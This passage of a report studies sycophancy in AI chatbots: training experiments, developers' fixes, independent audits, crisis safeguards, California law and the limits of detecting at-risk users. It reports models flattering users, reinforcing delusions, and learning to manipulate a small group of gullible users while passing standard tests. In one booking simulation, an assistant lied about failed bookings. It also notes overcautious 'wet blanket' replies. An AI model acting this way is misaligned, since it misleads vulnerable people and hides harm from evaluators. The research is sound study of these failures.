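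Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations with simulated users whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model could not see which ones. They varied the share of such users from none to half, then showed each model 1,000 disputes from Reddit. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in half of the disputes.

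Before this training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After it, the rate was about the same if none of the simulated users sought validation, and 3 to 4 points higher for every additional 10 percentage points of users who did. So a minority who wanted validation changed the replies that everyone received. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 when they made no request.

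The model also endorsed blameless posters more often, so it had become more likely to endorse any poster, not worse at telling who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers audit and report the mix of users in their training, much as they would a reward function. In their experiment, however, leaving out the validation-seekers kept sycophancy from rising but did not bring it below its starting level. Penalties for endorsement, which might have done so, worked in some training runs and failed in others.

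### Training on the situations that cause trouble

Anthropic has tried to lower sycophancy by finding where it occurs most and training on similar conversations. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. In one kind of failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side of a quarrel.

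The grader found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to train on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationship conversations made up 12% of guidance conversations, so the sycophantic ones among them were 3% of the total, or about one-third of all sycophantic guidance conversations. Spirituality would have had to account for about 8% of guidance conversations to produce as many. In Rose's figures on mothers' ages, more cases also come from a larger group at lower risk.

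Anthropic also looked at why Claude gave in. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. If pushback has the same effect everywhere, those six extra percentage points would add only about half a point of sycophancy, so the difference can explain only a little of the problem in relationship conversations. The rest must have other causes, perhaps including the one-sided accounts people give of their quarrels.

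The researchers identified common forms of pushback, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and created synthetic conversations that included them. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

Anthropic tested its next models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue a conversation partway through, as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This is a demanding test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and less often in other areas of guidance too. In one conversation, a user asked whether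 their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said that the texts themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The halved rate comes from this stress test, so it does not mean that sycophancy in everyday relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also cannot say how much of the improvement came from the synthetic conversations, because much else changed between the two models and the company had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without those conversations for comparison.

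This approach is population-wide, although it borrows from high-risk prevention by concentrating effort on risky situations. Anthropic gave the changed model to everyone, so it did not have to decide which users were vulnerable. A person whose marriage was in trouble benefited without anyone flagging them.

### Instructions and their side effects

A system prompt is a faster remedy than training, as OpenAI's Sunday-night change showed. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested two kinds of system prompt on eight versions of Google's Gemini. The 350 test messages invited sycophancy, for example by demanding praise or claiming authority for a false statement. A Gemini model graded the replies from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

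With no added instructions, the average sycophancy score was 2.21. A short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement and challenge false premises reduced it to 1.16. A longer protocol, which made the model check for a persona, verify the facts and then choose a stance, reduced it only to 1.42. On demands for praise, where Gemini was weakest, the short instruction lowered the average from 3.27 to 1.28.

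This is a large effect for a few sentences. But Keough's test could hardly have detected an overcorrection, because almost any reply that withheld agreement would have scored well, even a needlessly harsh one. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test of eight models that also counted failures to give users validation they deserved. With a prompt that stressed facts, the share of conversations that failed only by being sycophantic fell from 43.7% to 9.1%, but the share that failed only by withholding deserved validation rose from 4.3% to 16.9%. If the two failures are equally bad, the prompt still did more good than harm, since their combined share fell from 48% to 26%.

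Signal detection theory, which Zhang and colleagues used to analyze their model, explains why such a trade-off is likely. It separates how well a model distinguishes users who deserve endorsement from those who do not, called discrimination, from how readily it endorses anyone. Discrimination is

$$d' = z(\text{share of deserving users endorsed}) - z(\text{share of undeserving users endorsed})$$

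where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues' model started out endorsing 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.7. Suppose a developer raised the bar until the model endorsed only 10% of the posters at fault, but its discrimination stayed the same. It would then endorse only 28% of the blameless ones, less than half as many as before.

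A developer can avoid this problem only by making the model better at judging when a user is right. Larger models may already be much better at this than the small one in the experiment, but recent ones still overcorrect. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the related concern that a model trained not to give in may also fail to change its mind when it should.

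### Testing before release

After the April update, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to letting behavioral problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic had already built a sycophancy test in 2022, but the hard part is choosing a test that measures the right thing.

Many safety tests record only whether a model refused a harmful request, so they can miss sycophancy. In Keough's audit, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow" and asked Gemini to confirm that it was a breakthrough and not a delusion. Gemini called the user a visionary. The reply got the worst possible score for sycophancy but passed the refusal test because the request wasn't harmful. About 94% of mildly or moderately sycophantic replies also passed it.

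Tests designed to measure sycophancy can also miss it. After training, Zhang and colleagues' models endorsed at-fault posters 6 to 25 percentage points more often, but the Qwen versions' scores on a standard sycophancy benchmark changed by only about 4 points. Another benchmark counted warm replies as validating even if they said the poster was at fault. The researchers saw the increase only when they separated posters who were at fault from those who were not.

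### Are newer models less sycophantic?

GPT-5 was considerably less sycophantic than GPT-4o, though some users found it cold. In preliminary figures for GPT-5's main model, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users, according to *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on the benchmark site Wizwand.

Models from different companies still differ a good deal in how sycophantic they are. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with an invented user who had symptoms of psychosis. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user. The persona was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the chatbots. Luke Nicholls, who led the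 study, called the reinforcement of delusions "a preventable alignment failure", according to PC Gamer.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison using 589 passages from the real chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Another model replied to each of the user's messages, given the conversation up to that point. A language model then checked the replies for 16 behaviors, including endorsing a delusion and attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. The table shows the share of replies with each type of behavior in passages chosen to test for it.

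| Source of the replies | Delusional behavior | Sycophantic behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.9% |

The original chatbots look worst partly because the researchers picked passages in which those chatbots had behaved badly. GPT-4o produced most of those passages but did much better when it answered the same messages again. Its new answers are the fairer baseline for judging progress, and GPT-5.4 still does much better than that.

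Progress was not steady, however. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5.4 only returned to about GPT-4 Turbo's level. Keough found a similar pattern in Gemini. With no added instructions, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in generation 3.0. Gemini 2.5 therefore did badly on two quite different tests, which matters because Keough's audit has serious weaknesses. Its main judge was one of the models being tested, and the five people who checked the judge's scores were Keough, three family members and one other person.

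Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were reliably better in DelusionEval. Improvement in one behavior also did not guarantee improvement in another. Sycophancy had halved with Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's stress test on relationship advice. But in DelusionEval, the model showed relational behavior, such as expressing romantic affection for the user, in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

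Developers' reports on later models mostly compare each one with its predecessor. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that included user wellbeing, and describes the safety results of Claude Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with Mythos 5. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, including those where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Because each company uses its own tests, these comparisons can't show how much sycophancy remains across companies.

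### Does a lower average protect the most vulnerable?

Across the models in the DelusionEval table, those with more sycophantic behavior generally had more delusional behavior, much as countries with higher average blood pressure have more hypertension. But GPT-5.4 was about as sycophantic as GPT-4 Turbo, and its rate of delusional behavior was half as high. Reducing sycophancy also doesn't by itself teach a model what to do in a crisis. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model of all, yet it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

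The average could conceal harm to a few users, as one experiment shows. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about urges, such as to take drugs or steal. Only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging these urges, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the urges of that 2% while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

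After training, the model scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. This is unsurprising, because even if it went from never encouraging the 2% to always encouraging them, the average would rise by only two percentage points. A developer could also greatly reduce flattery of the other 98% and report a large improvement without helping the users in most danger.

Williams and colleagues found the harmful behavior hard to prevent. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved the model's test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. But in a simulated booking service, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

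Zhang and colleagues' results, published two years later, suggest that a model learns to target particular users only if it can tell them apart. When their model had no information about who wanted validation, it became more willing to endorse everyone. When they stated each user's goal during training, it endorsed at least 96% of users who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter than before with at-fault users who had other goals.

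Real assistants probably fall between the two cases. Few users announce that they want flattery, and in Zhang and colleagues' data, the first message poorly predicted what a user wanted. But assistants increasingly remember past conversations, which could reveal much more. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Both experiments used small models and simulated users, so they can't show which pattern is more common in practice. Still, they give developers a reason to test models separately on users who seem vulnerable rather than rely on an average.

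Long conversations are another reason the most vulnerable users may benefit less. In DelusionEval, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate rose to 41.1%. A test based on short chats therefore tends to underestimate the risk to people who talk to an assistant for hours a day.

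A single way of responding may not suit every vulnerable user either. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) compared simulated conversations with distressed users and deluded users. When models repeatedly accepted a distressed user's account, they became slightly more likely to take protective steps. With deluded users, repeated acceptance was associated with far fewer of these steps. Models can be kind without confirming a delusion. In conversations with deluded users, 73 to 81% of the open models' emotionally supportive replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with less than 5% for both proprietary models. To respond well to both groups, the default model has to recognize from the conversation whether the user is distressed or deluded.

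## What do companies do for users who seem at risk?

OpenAI originally specified one ideal behavior for all ChatGPT users, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company has since added protections that depend on the user's likely age, the content of the conversation, or what the user said in earlier ones. Most of these protections deal with crises such as suicidal thoughts, and few make the assistant less likely to agree with someone who is mistaken.

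### How ChatGPT handles a flagged conversation

In August 2025, OpenAI described a case in which its safeguards might fail. A user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might take this as playful and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

The measures OpenAI has since announced depend on an automated system first detecting signs of trouble. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that OpenAI would soon route conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, regardless of which model the user had picked. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

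That September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router was being tested, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). He said it works one message at a time, so the user returns to the usual model afterwards, and that it responds to "sensitive and emotional topics" in general. The Decoder reports that users get no notice of the switch, though ChatGPT will tell them which model is active if they ask.

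The reply should then change. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to tell the sleepless user that sleep deprivation is dangerous and that they should rest before doing anything else. But this user is elated, so a system that looks for distress could easily miss them. Their safety would then depend on how the default model was trained.

Probably nobody else would hear about this user, because OpenAI's alert for adults covers only self-harm. Suppose the user crashes a few days later and writes about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes what happens if they have already nominated a friend or relative who has accepted the role. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they see a serious safety concern,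 the contact gets a short message, without details of the chat, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts about acute distress. Threats to other people go to human reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

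Rose saw that screening tends to attract the people who need it least, and Trusted Contact has the same weakness. Someone who already believes they are invincible has little reason to nominate a contact, so they would have to do it while they were well.

### Targeting by age and by history

Age prediction applies to an account before anything has gone wrong, unlike the router, which reacts to a conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether the user is under 18 from how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, usage patterns and the age the user gave. If the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play.

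When OpenAI's system is unsure whether a user is a teenager, it applies the restrictions. An adult whom it mistakes for a teenager can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking service. OpenAI has chosen to inconvenience some adults to miss fewer teenagers. Youth is a very broad marker of risk, since most teenagers are not in crisis at any given time, but the restrictions can protect a teenager who never mentions being in trouble.

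A third kind of targeting uses a person's history. A request for help with a farewell letter looks ordinary unless the user wrote about suicide the week before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" to make such connections. A specially trained model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the general memory that personalizes its replies.

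OpenAI tested these updates, which also included new training, on simulated high-risk conversations. Within a single long conversation, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so it is unclear how many replies were still unsafe. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

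The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and replies written without them.

Safety summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not delusions. If a user spends months developing a theory that will supposedly change physics, that falls outside the summaries' scope unless the user also talks about violence or suicide.

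### Did the replies improve?

OpenAI's best-documented measure is an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, on October 3, 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers and advising on its goals. The update was population-wide in that it reached everyone who used the default model. But it was meant to change replies only when a conversation showed signs of trouble, so it would do little for someone who just wanted praise for a weak essay.

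OpenAI measured the results in three ways. A reply is undesired if it falls short of the company's detailed guides to good behavior in sensitive conversations.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Share of acceptable replies in automated tests, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
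| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company based its automated tests on cases its existing models were not yet handling well. This partly explains why those tests show the largest gains. The August model was almost bound to score badly, and its 27% does not mean it mishandled three-quarters of real conversations about psychosis. The clinicians also rated replies to especially difficult conversations. Only the first column estimates what happened in actual use.

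The clinicians found a surprisingly modest improvement by comparison. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further cut of 65% would bring the total reduction to about 74%, but the clinicians found a reduction of only 39% for severe mental health symptoms. The figures need not match, because they come from different sets of conversations. Still, the clinicians' estimate is more cautious and relies less on OpenAI's own graders.

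Clinicians also disagreed about what a good reply was. Any two of them agreed on 71 to 77% of replies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half of the replies were undesirable. This disagreement may have made the improvement look smaller than it was, because random rating errors reduce the measured difference between two models. It also means that a score of 92% measures how well the model follows OpenAI's guides, which some clinicians would dispute in particular cases.

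None of these figures measures harm to users. A person may receive an excellent reply and ignore it, or may have stopped taking medication weeks earlier. Researchers would have to follow users after their conversations to find out whether the update prevented hospital stays or suicides.

### Other companies and independent tests

Other developers use some of the same methods. Anthropic told Axios (*Study*, 2026) that it trains Claude with expert advice and uses classifiers to recognize a crisis and offer support in real time. Google told Axios that it was applying its long-standing approach to crisis support to its AI tools.

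In August 2026, the San Francisco nonprofit Transluce published a comparison of 77 model versions from about eight developers. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and used automated judges to look for 14 behaviors. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the users more realistic. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

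Transluce also compared companies' consumer chatbot apps with their models accessed directly through a developer interface (API). Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. This suggests that most of the improvement in replies came from the models' training, which reaches every user, and that the apps' extra layers added little. The comparison could not measure whether alerts to parents or trusted contacts help, because those alerts work outside the conversation.

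The audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the API and the chat interface, so the question isn't settled. In the chat interface, it found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, though both problems remained substantial.

In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reports new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

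### Which measures reduce sycophancy?

The October 2025 training directly addressed sycophancy, but only in conversations that suggest mental or emotional distress. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the model should not affirm ungrounded beliefs in those conversations. In a sample exchange, a frightened user says aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear but replies, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." In another, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks them and explains why other people still matter, whereas a more sycophantic model might have just accepted the compliment.

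Routing can reduce sycophancy indirectly if the second model is less sycophantic than the default. That was probably true when ChatGPT moved people from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The benefit shrinks as the default model becomes less sycophantic.

Crisis banners, safety summaries, and alerts to parents or trusted contacts may save lives, but they aren't designed to make the assistant less ready to agree. Neither are age restrictions, although limits on romantic role play might keep some teenagers from becoming attached to a chatbot that flatters them. Axios reports that Transluce increasingly found helpful and harmful content in the same reply. For example, a model might urge someone to seek support and also supply a story that encourages their delusion. The referral is an improvement on older models, which more often gave only the harmful content, but the reply still validates the delusion.

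Ordinary sycophancy usually won't trigger any of these protections. The user who pretended to be unemployed for two years showed no sign of crisis, and neither do most people who ask whether they were right in a quarrel, so only the default model protects them.

In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a public benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and used broad criteria, which left a gap in what developers knew about everyday cases such as a difficult relationship or ordinary stress. A brief by the Chinese outlet DoNews, *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), says the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, ranging from everyday problems to emergencies. The users include teenagers, adults and caregivers. Experts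 from 22 countries wrote 5,262 weighted criteria for grading the replies, or about four per conversation.

Criteria written for a particular conversation could catch a reply that is warm and seems harmless but takes the user's side far too quickly. The benchmark measures overall quality, though, so a model could improve its score by getting better at other things, such as practical advice.

### What the law requires

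California requires some protection for users at risk. Its law SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to "companion chatbots". Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) describes these as AI systems that can sustain a relationship with a user over multiple interactions, a definition that might also cover a general assistant with memory. Operators must have protocols to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

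SB 243 also requires operators to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them. TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots* reports that operators must also remind children every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees. The law therefore gives companies a financial reason to look for users in crisis, but no comparable reason to make their chatbots less flattering.

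*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed more bills to protect children online in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. Session limits could reduce harm from sycophancy without changing any reply, because OpenAI has found that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But limits for children would not help the adults in the recorded cases of delusion.

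AB 1064, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, might have come closer to regulating sycophancy itself. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other harmful behavior. Newsom feared such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics also said the bill would have required factually accurate replies and so left companies and regulators to decide what was factual. Even a workable rule on accuracy would miss much social sycophancy, which often involves no checkable claim.

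## How accurately can vulnerable users be identified?

A strategy that targets high-risk users can protect only the people it identifies. Because few users are in severe trouble in any given week, even a good detector may mostly flag people who are fine. Companies have published little about how accurate their detectors are, so the evidence comes mainly from arithmetic, tests with invented users and a handful of documented cases. Medicine has been trying to predict suicide and psychosis for much longer, and its experience is a useful guide to what is possible.

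### The base-rate problem

OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Suppose that 0.07% of a billion users, or 700,000 people, are psychotic or manic in a given week. (The 0.07% is OpenAI's 2025 estimate of the share who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so treating them all as true cases is a simplification.) A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which would be very good by psychiatric standards, would flag 630,000 of them and miss the other 70,000. It would also flag 1% of the remaining 999.3 million users, or about 10 million people who are neither psychotic nor manic, so only about 6% of the people it flagged would be true cases.

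In general, with base rate $p$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the positive predictive value is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false alarm rate, $1-c$. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase that share only from 5.9% to 6.5%. Cutting false alarms raises it far more, as the table shows for a detector that still catches 90% of cases.

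| Specificity | True cases flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630,000 | about 10 million | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630,000 | about 1 million | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630,000 | about 100,000 | 86% |

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 figures that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

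OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. This rate matters for routing because ChatGPT's router works one message at a time. If the router detected these conditions with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, fewer than 1% of the messages it flagged for them would be true cases.

However, the assumption of 99% specificity may be too pessimistic. If 0.07% is the share of users whom OpenAI's system flags, false alarms can't exceed 0.07% of users, so the specificity must be at least 99.93%. But a detector can easily be that specific if it misses most true cases, and OpenAI has not said how many its system misses.

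False alarms also add up because the company has to keep screening. If a detector with 99% specificity screened users every week and its errors were random, it would wrongly flag about 41% of healthy users at least once in a year. At 99.9% specificity, it would wrongly flag about 5%. Real errors are probably less random. A novelist who writes about paranoid characters might set off the detector every week, while most people never do. The detector would then wrongly flag fewer people, but it would flag some of them repeatedly.

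How much false flags matter depends on what happens after a flag. If ChatGPT only answers the next message a little more carefully, a company might accept being wrong 94% of the time. That rate would be hard to accept for messages to users' relatives, so OpenAI requires trained reviewers to check a case before it notifies a Trusted Contact. But reviewers can't make up for a poor detector at this scale. If each flag took five minutes, the 10.6 million flags in the first row of the table would occupy about 22,000 full-time reviewers. The company therefore has to send them only the most obvious cases, and it misses more of the others.

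### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

The best outside evidence on detection in a working product concerns teenagers. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, the settings, classifiers and instructions that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. It had tested ChatGPT with teen accounts that summer and ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all.

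Testers checked ChatGPT's alerts to parents by explicitly discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and none triggered an alert. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of conversation about sensitive topics. The Youth AI Safety Institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a teenager's words are. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts across 450 prompts, but the system's sensitivity can't be calculated from those figures because some of the prompts may not have called for an alert.

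If the institute is right, OpenAI may have had a sensible reason for the design. A teenager who has written about self-harm for weeks is more likely to be in danger than one who mentions it once, perhaps because of a song or a school assignment. Waiting for a history to build up raises the base rate of real danger among the accounts considered, which reduces false alarms. But it also means that parents hear nothing about a child who opens an account, says they want to die, and doesn't come back.

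ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute thought were warranted. Poor detection may have been only part of the system's failure, since Nix reported that chatbots can be good at spotting distress and still fail to refer people to help.

OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). This objection has some merit, because the testers were adults with a list of prompts, and a system that looks for patterns of use over time may treat such accounts differently from a real teenager's. But real teenagers open new accounts too, and OpenAI would know equally little about them. The larger gap in the evidence is how often parents would get an alert about a child who was fine, since the institute's published findings concern dangers that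 ChatGPT missed.

### Age prediction makes both kinds of error

OpenAI's age-prediction model is supposed to identify teenagers who give a false age. In the institute's tests, which lasted many days, accounts registered to adults never switched to ChatGPT for Teens, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

Conversely, after the worldwide rollout in January 2026, some adult subscribers complained that ChatGPT had put them in teen mode, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes. The article suggests that a new account, late-night use or an interest in topics popular with teenagers might be enough to cause this. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* confirms that the model may look at the general topics a user discusses, and concedes that the system is "not perfect". Its predictions can also change, so an adult who has used the normal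 version for some time may suddenly be moved to the restricted one.

None of this evidence gives an error rate. With a billion users, a model that was wrong about one adult in 10,000 would still give tens of thousands of people a reason to complain. The test accounts were few, and their behavior may not have been much like a 13-year-old's.

A detector that flags minors should be right much more often than one that flags psychosis, because teenagers are more common. If one account in ten belonged to a minor, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right about 91% of the accounts it flagged. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure for psychosis was only 6%. But most minors are not in crisis, and a company that relies on age leaves out every adult.

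### A man whom screening by history would have missed

One of those adults was Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter with no history of mental illness, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes a conversation of 300 hours and more than a million words. Brooks was paranoid for about three weeks and broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. A questionnaire about past diagnoses would have put him in the low-risk group, along with Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

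Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed the full transcripts with Brooks's permission. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that Adler used classifiers OpenAI had built with MIT to look for signs of trouble in ChatGPT's messages rather than in Brooks's past. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming Brooks's uniqueness.

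Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* notes that it isn't clear whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations at the time.

Adler's test is weaker evidence for detection than it looks, because he ran the classifiers on a conversation already known to have gone badly wrong. Their high rates suggest good sensitivity in one extreme case but don't measure specificity. If the same classifiers also find unwavering agreement in half of all chats about holiday plans, they couldn't have distinguished Brooks from other users. A simple experiment that is still missing would be to run them on a large random sample of ordinary long conversations and count the flags.

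Alex Taylor's medical history would have been a better guide to his risk, since he had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, but an assistant doesn't normally have access to a user's medical records. In April 2025 he came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. He told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. Its first replies appeared to encourage his anger. Its safety filters eventually activated and urged him to get help, but only after he had disclosed his plans. The police shot him dead that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

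The best argument for using conversations to identify vulnerable users is that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot that she had kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. A clinic's screening program would not have had access to those messages.

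But a developer also needs confirmed cases to train a detector and check its accuracy, and these are hard to get. An Observer investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished describes a British man, Jim, whose doctors now attribute a psychotic episode to his long use of a chatbot. It took months for anyone to make the connection. If a patient's own doctors are this slow to recognize a case, a company with only the transcript will often label it wrongly or not at all. The resulting detector may predict which transcripts look alarming to reviewers better than it predicts which users come to harm.

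### Do flags lead to action?

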